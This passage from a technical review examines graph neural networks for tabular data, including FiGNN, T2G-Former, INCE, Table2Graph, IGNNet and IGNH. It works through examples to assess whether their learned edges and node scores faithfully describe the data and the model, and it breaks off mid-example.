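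FiGNN has no node for the target. The readout computes a score and a weight at each feature's node and adds up the products.

**T2G-Former** combines a score that depends on the record's values with an on/off switch that is the same for all records. Each column has a learned vector, and the switch for the edge between two columns is on when the similarity of their vectors plus a learned bias is above zero. With a bias of −0.2, the switch is on at a similarity of 0.3 and off at 0.1. Yan and colleagues regard the switches as the underlying knowledge about the task.

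Their printed formula multiplies each score by its switch (1 or 0) and then applies a softmax. This does not remove a closed edge, because a softmax gives a score of zero a positive weight. If two open edges have scores of 2 and −1, and a closed edge has 0, the weights are 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11, so the closed edge gets more weight than the open edge with a score of −1. Dubbeldam and colleagues note that the released code adds the score and the switch instead, which does close the edge if "off" stands for a large negative number. T2G-Former has a separate readout node that collects information from the features at every layer and supplies the prediction, so it acts as a target node.

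*Graph Neural Network contextual embedding for Deep Learning on tabular data* (Villaizán-Vallelado, Salvatori and colleagues, 2024) describes INCE, which places a vector on each edge instead of a weight. Every pair of features has two edges, one in each direction. In each layer, a small network shared by all edges computes an edge's new vector from its old one and the representations of its two nodes. The layer then updates each node using the sum of its incoming edge vectors. An extra node, linked to all the features, supplies the prediction.

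INCE represents each edge as a vector and has no single number for its strength, so the INCE paper derives one afterwards. It measures how far each edge vector lies from the average of all edge vectors in the test data, converts that distance into a p-value, and averages the p-values over the rows. A low p-value means the message is unusual, which the paper treats as a sign that it is important. But a network can also rely on a message that is similar to the others.

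**Table2Graph** learns one adjacency matrix for the whole table. Each row of the matrix adds up to one, so its entries can serve as probabilities. Zhou and colleagues expected that training on the prediction error alone would produce a dense and unstable matrix, so they added two terms. For the first, the training procedure samples a few edges for each feature according to the probabilities. If the current reward (one divided by the prediction loss) exceeds its running average, the sampled edges become more probable; otherwise they become less probable. The second term uses the sum of each row's squared entries to control how concentrated the row is. Three equal probabilities give a sum of 0.33, while 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.66. The term favours higher sums but penalises extreme ones. Like FiGNN, the model has no target node.

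| Model | What an edge holds | Same for every record? | Node for the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiGNN | A softmax weight | No | No |
| T2G-Former | A softmax weight and an on/off switch | Only the switch | Yes |
| INCE | A vector | No | Yes |
| Table2Graph | A probability | Yes | No |

Learned edges seem to help prediction a little. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on Criteo, a network with equal weights on all edges reached an AUC of 0.8029, compared with 0.8062 for FiGNN and 0.8089 for Table2Graph. When Yan and colleagues replaced their learned graphs with ordinary attention, accuracy on one dataset fell from 73.7% to 73.2%. These gains are a reason to let edge weights differ, but they don't show that a particular edge has the meaning its designer assigns to it.

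### Judging a heat map by its plausibility

Designers have usually defended their edges by arguing that they look sensible. Li, Cui and colleagues averaged FiGNN's edge weights over a dataset of mobile advertisements. The hour of the day had strong relations with other features, which they found reasonable because people browse at all hours. The device's identifiers had weak relations, which they explained by saying that the identifiers are nearly equivalent to the user and hardly influenced by other features. If those relations had been strong, they could have been explained just as easily by saying that everything depends on who the user is.

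Yan and colleagues examined the edges T2G-Former learned from a table of Californian house prices. They called the edge between median income and household size reasonable, and suggested that the edges from longitude to house age, number of rooms and population were probably due to "dataset bias". But longitude in California separates the coast from the interior, which is a good reason for it to be related to population. If we take sensible edges as support for the model and attribute odd ones to bias in the data, no heat map of the edges can be evidence against the model.

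The INCE paper averages the edge p-values at each feature and compares the resulting feature ranking with one from KernelSHAP. The rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.85 on five datasets, though some of these have as few as eight features. This gives some support to the feature ranking but does not test the edges, because different edges can produce the same averages. With four features, for example, a graph with strong edges 1–2 and 3–4 gives every feature the same average as one with strong edges 1–3 and 2–4.

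### Three meanings of "interaction"

Researchers use the word for at least three relations:

- **Correlation:** the two features tend to rise and fall together.
- **Direct dependence:** one feature still carries information about the other when the values of all the remaining features are known.
- **Joint effect:** the effect of one feature on the target depends on the value of the other.

A chain of three features separates correlation from direct dependence. Suppose that schooling (x0) affects income (x1) and income affects rent (x2), with no other connection between them. If the relations are linear and neighbours in the chain correlate at 0.8, schooling and rent correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Their partial correlation, which takes out what income accounts for, is

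(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)] = 0 / 0.36 = 0

Schooling and income, by contrast, have a partial correlation of 0.62 given rent. A correlation graph with a threshold of 0.5 therefore joins all three features, while a graph of direct dependence omits the edge between schooling and rent (x0–x2). Omitting it does not make predictions of rent worse. Schooling alone explains 41% of the variance in rent, but income alone explains 64%, and using both still explains 64%.

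Direct dependence is relative to the columns in the table. Without an income column, schooling and rent would be directly dependent, since nothing else in the table accounts for their correlation. Measurement error has a similar effect. If recorded income includes random error with a quarter of the variance of true income, the partial correlation between schooling and rent is 0.26 instead of 0. A graph for a real table can therefore contain an edge between two features that have no direct connection in the world.

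An exclusive-or target separates a joint effect from the other two relations. Let x1 and x2 be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the target be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The features do not correlate with each other, and neither correlates with the target, which is 1 half the time whatever the value of x1. Together, however, they determine it completely. The size of a joint effect can be measured as

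f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

where f(x1, x2) is the target. For exclusive-or this gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. For a target that simply adds the features, it gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

Including the target as a node can also change which features are connected. In the exclusive-or example, x1 and x2 are independent, but anyone who knows that the target is 1 can infer x2 from x1. A graph of direct dependence that includes the target must therefore connect the two features. It must also connect them when the target is their sum, because x2 can again be inferred from x1 once the sum is known. Such an edge is therefore not enough to tell whether the features affect the target jointly or separately.

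*Some Insights of Construction of Feature Graph to Learn Pairwise Feature Interactions* (Yamchote, Htet Win and colleagues, 2025) studies joint effects between features, such as x₁x₂ in the target y = x₁x₂ + x₃. In its experiments on synthetic data, graph networks needed the edges between interacting features, and other edges acted as noise. The paper also shows that several graphs can suit the same target. For the product x₀x₁x₂, the three features must be connected, but either a triangle or the path x₀–x₁–x₂ works, because information from x₀ can reach x₂ through x₁. A missing edge between x₀ and x₂ therefore does not prove that the two features have no joint effect.

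### Comparing the edges with a known graph

Real tables do not come with a true graph, so researchers who want to check the learned edges have to generate their own data. Zhou and colleagues constructed a target from ten features in which two groups of three features and two pairs had joint effects, which makes eight interacting pairs out of 45. They scored each method by an edge AUC, with the interacting pairs as positives and all other pairs as negatives. Table2Graph scored 0.971 and FiGNN 0.497. The best of the other methods, RuleFit, which builds a model from decision rules, scored 0.797. A trained feature graph can therefore recover joint effects, though this evidence comes from a single target function.

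Dubbeldam and colleagues tested for direct dependence. They generated six datasets with ten columns each and picked one column at random as the target. Three of the datasets are Gaussian. For each of these, they included each of the 45 possible edges with probability 0.267, or about 12 edges on average. They then drew a covariance matrix in which any two columns without an edge between them have a partial correlation of zero, and sampled rows from the corresponding normal distribution, so all relations in these datasets are linear.

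The other three datasets come from causal models with non-linear relations. Ten columns are arranged in three layers below three hidden root causes. Each column depends on some of those in the layer above through a smooth function such as (x₁x₂ + x₁²)/2, plus noise. To obtain the graph of direct dependence, the researchers dropped the directions of the arrows and joined any two columns that affect the same third column, for the reason given in the exclusive-or example. They then removed the hidden causes and joined the columns that had shared a hidden cause.

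Dubbeldam and colleagues tested FiGNN, T2G-Former and INCE, the only feature-graph models with public code. They excluded Table2Graph because its code was not public. They also tested FT-Transformer, an attention-based network for tables that has a node for the target but was not designed as a graph model. After up to 50 trials to tune each model's settings, they trained it on 1,000 to 4,000 rows to predict the target. For comparison, they used BDgraph, a statistical method designed to estimate the graph.

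They turned each trained network into one adjacency matrix. For FiGNN, T2G-Former and FT-Transformer, they averaged the attention weights over all test rows, layers and heads (the parallel sets of weights within a layer). They then set the self-loops to zero and divided each row of the matrix by its largest entry, so that a feature could have several strong edges. For INCE, they subtracted the averaged p-value from one. FiGNN has no target node, so they filled that node's row and column with zeros.

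In the chain x0–x1–x2, weights of 0.7 and 0.4 on the true edges and 0.5 on x0–x2 would give an edge AUC of 0.5, since only one of the true edges outranks the false one. These are the averages for the models trained on 4,000 rows:

| Dataset | FT-Transformer | FiGNN | INCE | T2G-Former | BDgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
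| Gaussian 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Causal 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Causal 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Causal 3 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Every deep model averages close to 0.5 across the datasets. BDgraph recovers the Gaussian graphs almost perfectly and does moderately well on the causal ones, even though it assumes linear relations. On two of the datasets, increasing the training set to as many as 100,000 rows, with default settings, did not improve the deep models' edges.

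The average hides differences between datasets. On the first causal dataset, FT-Transformer scored between 0.71 and 0.75 at all four training sizes, better than BDgraph. On the second, it scored between 0.37 and 0.39. Results this consistent are unlikely to be noise, so the attention weights appear to be related to the true graph, but true edges tend to have larger weights on one dataset and smaller weights on the other. This does not help users, because they do not know the true graph and cannot tell which pattern applies.

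The zeros may partly explain FiGNN's lowest scores. Suppose 5 of 12 true edges involve the target. The zeros put all five below every edge between two input features. If the model ranked the remaining edges at random, its expected AUC would be 0.35, not 0.5.

### Better predictions with the true edges

Dubbeldam and colleagues also trained each model with only the true edges open. The gains were largest on the first causal dataset. The figures are R², the share of the target's variance that the model explains:

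| Model | 1,000 rows, all edges | 1,000 rows, true edges | 4,000 rows, all edges | 4,000 rows, true edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.685 | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| FiGNN | 0.686 | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.713 |
| INCE | 0.617 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.720 |
| T2G-Former | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.722 |

The true edges helped most when data were scarce, and they usually helped every model except FiGNN. But TabPFN did as well or better on this dataset without a graph, scoring 0.720 with 1,000 rows and 0.729 with 4,000.

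Dubbeldam and colleagues conclude that an accurate graph improves predictions because the network no longer has to learn to ignore false edges. A simpler explanation may be that the graph selects the right columns in advance, which usually helps when data are scarce. In a graph of direct dependence, the target's neighbours contain all the information the table has about the target, so linking the target node only to those columns excludes the ones that add nothing. The gain might have little to do with the edges between the input features.

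Column selection would also explain FiGNN's results. Its readout uses every feature's node regardless of the edges, so closing edges does not exclude any columns. Dubbeldam and colleagues suspect that FiGNN's lack of a target node also contributes. When they rebuilt T2G-Former without one, it gained less from the true edges. They did not close only the target's false edges, or train a plain network on the target's neighbours alone. Either experiment would show how much of the gain comes from column selection.

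### How far the result reaches

Ten columns are few, and Dubbeldam and colleagues acknowledge that real tables may have larger graphs, categorical features and missing causes. They argue that a model which fails on small, clean graphs is unlikely to succeed on harder ones. This is reasonable, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to interpret the edges learned from a larger table.

Averaging is a more serious concern. If one attention head gives two edges weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both edges average 0.5, which hides the difference between the heads. Averaging over layers has a similar problem. After the first layer, the node for income also holds information from other features, so an edge from that node no longer represents income alone. Dubbeldam and colleagues found no strong evidence that another way of combining the weights would recover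 the graph much better. Still, the low scores apply to averaged matrices, and it would be informative to score the first layer separately, since each node there still holds mainly its own feature.

The training task also does little to make the networks learn the whole graph. BDgraph models all ten columns, whereas the deep models learn to predict only one. In the chain, a network that predicts rent needs the edge from income, but the edge between schooling and income does not improve its predictions. Of the 45 pairs in each dataset, 36 do not involve the target, but the AUC counts all pairs equally, so a network could identify the target's neighbours correctly and still score close to 0.5. An AUC computed on the target's edges alone would show whether any of the models identified those neighbours, but the researchers give only one figure for the whole graph.

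The results are thus good evidence against treating these matrices as maps of the data. Dubbeldam and colleagues also infer that attention and message passing do not capture feature interactions effectively. This does not follow, because edges, like attributions, can describe the model correctly without describing the data correctly. If a network predicts rent partly from schooling, a strong edge from schooling to rent is correct about the network, even though rent does not depend directly on schooling. An edge can also be correct about the data but misleading about the network. The edge from income may reflect a real dependence and have a large weight, while the network's matrices shrink its message to almost nothing.

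### Masking an edge

Masking edges in a trained model can test whether the model uses them, which comparing the edges with the true graph cannot do. The tester masks one edge at a time in every layer and head, without changing any other parameter, and records how much the predictions for held-out rows change. The tester then compares these changes with the edge weights. If the weights are faithful, masking the strongest edges should change the predictions most, and clearly more than masking the same number of edges at random. Dubbeldam and colleagues masked edges before training, so their experiment shows how well a model can do without those edges, not whether a model that has them uses them.

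The result can depend on how the tester removes the edge. Suppose a node receives three messages with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Deleting the strongest leaves a total weight of 0.4, which the network never encountered in training, so the predictions may change just because the total is unusual. Rescaling the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25 restores the total but amplifies their messages. The tester can also replace the strongest message with its average over many rows, which removes the information about this row but keeps the message at a typical size. A large change under only one of these methods may be an artefact, so it is worth trying more than one.

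If disabling an edge does not change the predictions, the edge may still matter, because another edge may carry the same information or the information may take an indirect path, such as from x0 to x2 through x1. The tester should therefore disable some edges together, including all the paths between two features.

Even a large change shows only that the message matters, not that the two features have a joint effect. To check for one, the tester can compute f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) from the model's predictions with the edge open and then closed. For a network that has learned exclusive-or perfectly, the value is −2 with the edge open. If closing the edge changes it to 0, the network needs that edge to combine the two features. If the value stays at −2, the network can combine them through other nodes or in the readout.

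## A model that scores its own features: IGNNet and IGNH

IGNNet fixes its edges before training, setting each one to the correlation between two columns. This makes clear what an edge means, which is uncertain when a network learns its own edges. The explanation is a score for every node, and the scores add up to the prediction. Alkhatib and colleagues posted the method in August 2023 and published it at a conference in 2024. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Heterogeneous Tabular Data* (Alkhatib and Boström, 2024) introduced IGNH, a version for tables with many categorical columns.

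### From a table to a graph

IGNNet takes only numeric input, so it starts with one-hot encoding, which replaces each categorical column with a 0-or-1 column per category. It then rescales every column by subtracting the smallest training value and dividing by the range, which puts the training values between 0 and 1. Each resulting column becomes a node.

For example, a table might have three columns for age, blood pressure and smoking (yes or no), with training rows that range from 20 to 80 in age and from 100 to 200 in blood pressure. The graph for a 65-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 150 then has four nodes, with the values 0.75 for age, 0.5 for blood pressure, 1 for "smoker" and 0 for "non-smoker".

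The edge between two nodes is their Pearson correlation over the training rows:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

IGNNet keeps the sign, so a negative correlation sends a negative message. It drops every edge weaker than 0.2 in absolute value, or 0.05 if no correlation in the table reaches 0.2. Suppose that age correlates at 0.5 with blood pressure and −0.1 with smoking, and that blood pressure correlates at 0.3 with smoking. The non-smoker column mirrors the smoker column, so its correlations have the opposite signs. With a self-loop of 4, the adjacency matrix is:

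| | Age | Blood pressure | Smoker | Non-smoker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | 0.5 | 4 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Smoker | 0 | 0.3 | 4 | −1 |
| Non-smoker | 0 | −0.3 | −1 | 4 |

All patients share this matrix. Its strongest edge, between the two smoking nodes, comes from the encoding and carries no information about patients.

The user chooses the weight of the self-loop. Alkhatib and colleagues set it so that the self-loop makes up 70% to 90% of the weighted sum at a node, on average. In the example, it makes up 89% at the age node (4 out of 4.5) and 75% at each smoking node (4 out of 5.3, ignoring signs). A node with many strong neighbours needs a heavier self-loop to reach that share, so the weights in their experiments range from 1 on Phonemes, which has 5 columns, to 400 on Indian Pines, which has 220.

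The threshold produces graphs of very different density across datasets. On Indian Pines, 20,364 of the 24,090 possible feature pairs have an edge, compared with only 3 of 496 on Bank 32 nh.

### From the graph to a score

A linear layer first turns each node's value into 64 numbers. Six message-passing layers then apply the update from the first section, with ReLU as the non-linear function. Between these layers, other learned transformations act on each node separately. Four skip connections carry earlier representations past some of the layers, and batch normalisation keeps the numbers in a stable range.

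The readout then reduces each node to a single number. It has eight layers with no activation functions between them, so in a trained network they amount to one linear function. A sigmoid then maps the result to a node value gᵢ between 0 and 1. The prediction is

ŷ = link( b + Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ )

where b is a learned bias and wᵢ is a learned weight that is the same for every record. For two classes the link function is the sigmoid. For more classes it is the softmax, and each class has its own set of weights. The node score is the product wᵢgᵢ.

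To follow the smoker through a reduced version of the network, let each node hold one number instead of 64, and use a single layer with w = 0.2:

- Age: 0.2 × (4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.65
- Blood pressure: 0.2 × (4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 × 0) = 0.535
- Smoker: 0.2 × (4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0) = 0.83
- Non-smoker: 0.2 × (4 × 0 − 0.3 × 0.5 − 1 × 1) = −0.23, which ReLU turns into 0

If training has produced the readout gᵢ = sigmoid(4hᵢ − 2), where hᵢ is the number at node i after message passing, and the weights below, the scores are:

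| Node | After message passing | Node value gᵢ | Weight wᵢ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.65 | 0.646 | 2 | 1.29 |
| Blood pressure | 0.535 | 0.535 | 2 | 1.07 |
| Smoker | 0.83 | 0.789 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Non-smoker | 0 | 0.119 | −1 | −0.12 |

The scores add up to 3.03. Adding the bias of −2.5 gives 0.53, which the sigmoid converts to a predicted risk of 0.63. The non-smoker node gets a score even though the patient smokes, because a sigmoid never reaches zero.

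### Three conditions for interpretability

This kind of readout could be added to any graph network, but its scores would mean little if earlier layers had already mixed the features so much that they could no longer be told apart. Alkhatib and colleagues therefore impose three conditions on message passing.

Every feature must keep its own node through all the layers, so that each score comes from a single node. In an ordinary network, each hidden unit mixes all the features from the first layer on. Every node must also have a heavily weighted self-loop, so that its own message does not fade as messages from other nodes arrive in each layer. Finally, a node may exchange messages only with nodes whose features correlate with its own, and the correlation sets the strength and sign of each message. This is meant to keep the information entering a node related to its feature.

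The last condition limits each layer separately, so six layers can still bring in information from features six steps away. The conditions alone therefore do not guarantee that a node's score mainly reflects its own feature.

Alkhatib and Boström count the readout as a further condition and call it injective, meaning that different node representations always give different numbers. No linear function that maps 64 numbers to one can be injective. With two inputs and both weights equal to 1, for example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give 3. The readout does, however, process each node separately.

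Restricting edges to correlated features also limits what the model can learn. In the exclusive-or example, the two features do not correlate, so IGNNet puts no edge between them. If no other nodes connect them, each score depends on only one feature, and the prediction depends on the sum of the two scores. The sums for (1,0) and (0,1) add up to the same total as the sums for (0,0) and (1,1). The first two, where the target is 1, therefore cannot both lie above a cut-off while the last two lie below it, so the model must get at least one of the four cases wrong.

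Alkhatib and colleagues list a graph without edges as a limitation of their method. Such a graph would be ideal for explanation, because each score would depend only on its own feature. The graph for the Bank 32 nh dataset comes close. Its three edges connect at most six features, so for the other 26 the model is a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. IGNNet's AUC on this dataset is 0.887.

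### Ablations: self-loops, threshold and depth

Alkhatib and colleagues changed one setting at a time and retrained the network on 30 datasets. The means below come from averaging the AUCs they report for each dataset:

| Setting | Mean of 30 datasets | Madelon | Phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.891 | 0.906 | 0.922 |
| Self-loop above 90% of the sum | 0.878 | 0.717 | 0.919 |
| Self-loop of 1 | 0.874 | 0.910 | 0.924 |
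| No self-loop | 0.868 | 0.895 | 0.890 |
| No correlation threshold | 0.883 | 0.855 | 0.941 |
| Three layers | 0.871 | 0.807 | 0.915 |
| One layer | 0.861 | 0.686 | 0.895 |

In significance tests, the default beat all three changes to the self-loop, and using a threshold beat using none. Performance generally improved with more layers.

Small differences on a single dataset mean little because each AUC is given without a measure of spread. The default self-loop on Phonemes is 1, so the AUCs of 0.922 and 0.924 seem to come from two runs of the same model. On Pollen, where the model does no better than guessing, the default scores 0.525 in the ablation and 0.492 in the main comparison.

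Madelon accounts for half of the average loss from heavier self-loops. The median change is −0.003, so on most datasets IGNNet performs almost as well when neighbours contribute less than 10%. Madelon is an artificial dataset in which only 20 of the 500 features are useful, mostly in combination, so a model that adds up separate feature effects does badly. IGNNet therefore needs to pass information between nodes on Madelon, and both heavier self-loops and fewer layers reduce how much is passed.

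Removing the self-loops lowers the AUC by 0.022 on average. Nodes then no longer pass their own values to themselves during message passing, although the skip connections may preserve some of that information. Without self-loops, the network still reaches an AUC of 0.895 on Madelon. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that each node still represents its own feature, which is the purpose of the self-loops.

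The effect of depth is harder to interpret because Alkhatib and colleagues removed the transformations between the layers along with the layers. Mozilla4 has five nodes and a single edge, so extra layers cannot bring in features from further away. Reducing the network to one layer still lowers its AUC from 0.954 to 0.862. Most of the benefit of depth on this dataset probably comes from more flexible functions of the individual features, not from the graph. An ablation with no edges would show how much the graph contributes, but there is none.

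The threshold improves performance on average, but not on every dataset. On Phonemes, it keeps two of the ten possible edges, and removing the threshold raises the AUC by 0.019. On Tic Tac Toe, where a win depends on three squares together, removing the threshold raises the AUC from 0.846 to 0.876. Both gains are consistent with the threshold deleting edges that the network needs to model joint effects.

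A low threshold can instead add edges between unrelated features. For Madelon, Alkhatib and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05, which produced 6,033 edges from 1,560 training rows. If all 500 features were independent, about 6,000 of the 124,750 correlations would still pass that threshold by chance, so nearly all of Madelon's edges could be noise.

### OGNNet, the opaque variant

Reducing each node to one number and adding up those numbers might lower accuracy. To measure how much, Alkhatib and colleagues built OGNNet, which keeps the message-passing layers but joins all the node representations into one list and feeds it to an ordinary neural network with 1,024 hidden units. This final network can combine features freely, so no part of the prediction belongs to a single node.

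OGNNet had the best average rank of the six methods in the main comparison, just ahead of IGNNet, but the difference was not significant. OGNNet had the higher AUC on 18 of 35 datasets and IGNNet on 13, with four ties. OGNNet's largest lead was on Phonemes (0.960 against 0.922), where IGNNet has few edges for combining features. It fell furthest behind on Madelon (0.718 against 0.906). If each of Madelon's 500 nodes holds 64 numbers, OGNNet's final network has almost 33 million weights in its first layer, far too many to estimate from 1,560 training rows. IGNNet probably overfits less there because its readout is simple.

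OGNNet has the same correlation edges and heavy self-loops as IGNNet, so comparing the two measures only how the readout affects performance. Measuring the combined effect of all the conditions would require an opaque network whose edges are also unconstrained.

### What IGNH changes

One-hot encoding can make IGNNet's graph very large. The Speed Dating dataset, for example, has 120 columns but becomes a graph of 500 nodes. IGNH instead keeps one node per column. It gives each category an embedding, a learned list of numbers, and projects numerical values to lists of the same length. Missing categories get their own code.

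IGNH also replaces the correlation measure for pairs that include a categorical column. For a numerical and a categorical column, it computes the point-biserial correlation for each category:

r = [ (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ ] · √( n₁n₀ / n² )

Here μ₁ is the mean of the numerical column in the n₁ rows that belong to the category, μ₀ is its mean in the other n₀ rows, n is the total number of rows, and σ is the column's standard deviation over all n rows. IGNH averages the significant correlations into one edge weight. It applies Fisher's transformation before averaging, which stretches values near −1 and 1, and reverses it afterwards.

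For two categorical columns, it uses Kendall's coefficient. This compares every pair of rows and counts the pair as concordant if the row with the higher value in one column also has the higher value in the other, and as discordant if the order is reversed. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n rows, and no ties, the coefficient is

τ = (C − D) / [ n(n − 1) / 2 ]

An edge stays in the graph if its correlation, however small, differs from zero at the 0.05 significance level. Alkhatib and Boström chose this test to avoid graphs without edges. The rest of the design follows IGNNet, with six layers and self-loops that make up about 90% of the sum.

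The two models' performance did not differ significantly on 15 datasets that Alkhatib and Boström describe as mainly numerical. This result provides little evidence about the new treatment of categories, which they did not compare with one-hot encoding on mostly categorical tables. They also did not test the new correlation measures separately.

### Problems with the new edge rules

Averaging the point-biserial correlations can erase a real association. In the patient example, blood pressure correlates at 0.3 with "smoker" and −0.3 with "non-smoker", so the average is 0. This happens for every column with two categories, such as sex, however strong its association with a numerical column. The published procedure avoids this only if the software drops one of the two indicator columns. It can also happen with more than two categories. If three hospital wards of equal size have mean blood pressures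 of 120, 130 and 140, the correlations for the first and last cancel and the middle one is zero, so the average is again 0.

Kendall's coefficient has a different weakness: it needs an order, and many categories have none. IGNH numbers the categories from one upwards, and the result depends on that numbering. Suppose three shops, numbered 1, 2 and 3, each sell a single product, so that the shop determines the product completely. With one sale per shop, the coefficient depends on how the products are numbered:

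| Product numbers in shops 1, 2, 3 | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.33 |
| 2, 3, 1 | −0.33 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −1 |

The data are the same in every row of this table, but the edge changes in size and even in sign. The coefficient suits ordered categories such as "mild, moderate, severe". For unordered ones, a measure that ignores the numbering, such as Cramér's V, would be better, though it gives no sign.

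A correlation can pass the significance test even if it is small, as long as it is distinguishable from zero. For Pearson correlations the cut-off is roughly 1.96/√n, where n is the number of rows. This is 0.062 with 1,000 rows and 0.002 with the 950,000 training rows of Autos, the largest training set in the IGNH experiments. At that size, almost any departure from independence produces an edge. Pairs of independent columns also pass the test 5% of the time at any table size. With Madelon's 1,560 rows, the cut-off is almost exactly IGNNet's threshold of 0.05, so switching to the test would leave Madelon's accidental edges in place.

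Alkhatib and Boström adjust the self-loop's weight to the neighbours instead of fixing it, so even tiny edges can matter. In Poker Hand, the columns are the suits and ranks of five cards. Two cards from the same deck are almost independent. Their slight correlation, about −0.02, arises only because the same card cannot appear twice. With 768,756 training rows, that is enough for an edge. Alkhatib and Boström set the self-loop to just 0.6 to keep it near 90% of the sum, so neighbours contribute about 10% even though their correlations with the node are negligible.

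IGNH reaches an AUC of 0.994 on Poker Hand. A pair or a flush depends on several cards at once, and the readout only adds up node scores, so the network must combine the cards during message passing. It needs edges to pass information between cards, even though the correlations on those edges are not useful for recognizing poker hands. The strength of an edge in IGNH's graph therefore shows how correlated two columns are, but is a poor guide to how much the model relies on combining them.

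### What the user sees

Both models output a prediction, a bias and one score per node for each record, in a single pass through the network. IGNNet took about 4 to 11 milliseconds per record on a laptop graphics card. Alkhatib and colleagues display the ten largest scores as a bar chart. IGNNet scores every category of a categorical column, including those that do not apply to the record, while IGNH gives the whole column one score. If there are more than two classes, each class has its own scores. Helena, a dataset with 27 features and 100 classes, therefore yields 2,700 scores per record.

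Alkhatib and colleagues illustrate the scores with a person from Adult, a census table for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The predicted probability is 0.495, just below the cut-off. The score largest in magnitude is −3.67, for a capital gain of 2,885. When they raised the capital gain to 6,000 and kept the other features the same, its score rose to −0.82 and the predicted probability rose to 0.944.

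Before the sigmoid, the two predictions correspond to totals of −0.02 and 2.82, a rise of 2.84. The capital-gain score rose by 2.85, so almost all of the change came from that feature's own score.

The sign of the score is misleading, however. A capital gain of 6,000 is far above the training average of 1,068 and pushes the predicted probability of a high income close to 1, yet its score is negative. Node values always lie between 0 and 1, so each score takes the sign of its learned weight. The capital-gain weight is negative, so no amount of capital gain can produce a positive score. Alkhatib and colleagues suggest reading the scores like those of a logistic regression or SHAP, but a user who read this score as a SHAP value would wrongly conclude that the capital gain lowered the prediction compared with the average.

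Subtracting each node's average score over the training data from its score, and adding those averages to the bias, would make the signs easier to interpret without changing any prediction. For example, if the average age score in the patient table were 1.10, the smoker's 1.29 would become +0.19, meaning that the age node's contribution is slightly above its average.

Alkhatib and Boström give a similar example for IGNH, from the financial dataset Numerai 28.6. Setting the feature with the largest score to zero lowered the prediction from 0.52 to 0.497 and the feature's score from 0.12 to 0.03. The change in the score again accounts for almost the whole change in the prediction. But IGNH's AUC on this dataset is only 0.525, so the scores explain a model that does little better than guessing.

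### Later work

The same research group has since moved from graphs towards training the scores directly. In Alkhatib (2025), in *Addressing Shortcomings of Explainable Machine Learning Methods*, a doctoral thesis, the two graph models appear alongside ViaSHAP, a method that learns Shapley values and adds them up to make its prediction. Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, describe ViaSHAP in full. It needs no graph. Any network that outputs one score φᵢ per feature will do, and training adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

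( f(x_S) − f(0) − Σ_{i in S} φᵢ(x) )²

S is a random group of features, f(x_S) is the model's output when all other features take their baseline values, and f(0) is its output when all features take their baseline values. The penalty is small when the scores of any group add up to f(x_S) − f(0), the change in output due to that group alone. IGNNet and IGNH don't use this penalty, so nothing in their training pushes the scores towards Shapley values.

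For the model 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂ from the first section, with the case (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), x₁ alone gives 2 and x₂ alone gives 0. The Shapley values, 2.5 and 0.5, each differ from these outputs by 0.5, for a total squared error of 0.5. Every other pair of scores that adds up to 3 has a larger error. The remaining error comes from the joint effect of the two features in the product term, and the network can reduce it during training by weakening that effect. A very heavy penalty may therefore favour models whose feature effects add up. In the ViaSHAP experiments, predictive performance was stable over a wide range of penalty weights, but the model failed to learn properly when the weight was extremely large.

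The IGNNet and IGNH papers describe the models' scores as aligned with the true Shapley values. In the later ViaSHAP paper, Alkhatib and colleagues are more cautious and include both models among explainable networks whose explanations "do not always correspond to Shapley values".

Evidence from outside the group is scarce. The code for IGNNet and IGNH is public, but no independent replication of either seems to have appeared, and the comparison of feature graphs by Dubbeldam and colleagues covered only models that learn their edges. The nearest independent work is a separate design, *FOG* (Tsou, Li and colleagues, 2025), which also turns tables into feature graphs but adds a component that learns how important each feature is for each record.

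## Whether a node's score belongs to its feature

Every node in IGNNet and IGNH is named after a feature, so a bar chart of the node scores looks like a list of what each feature contributed. Alkhatib and Boström call the scores exact feature attributions, meaning that they add up to the prediction. With the bias included, they do add up to the prediction expressed as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. The sigmoid converts log-odds to a probability, so log-odds of 0 become 0.5 and log-odds of 2 become 0.88.

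The swapped attributions in the first section showed that a total can be correct even when its parts are wrong. Alkhatib and Boström also make the much stronger claim that the attributions "are the same as the Shapley attributions" from a post-hoc method. A Shapley value depends on how the output changes when a feature changes, while a node score depends on everything message passing has brought to the node, including other features' values.

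### Credit at the wrong node

Two features and one layer are enough to separate the two quantities. Suppose that node 1 holds

h₁ = 0.8·x₁ + 0.2·x₂

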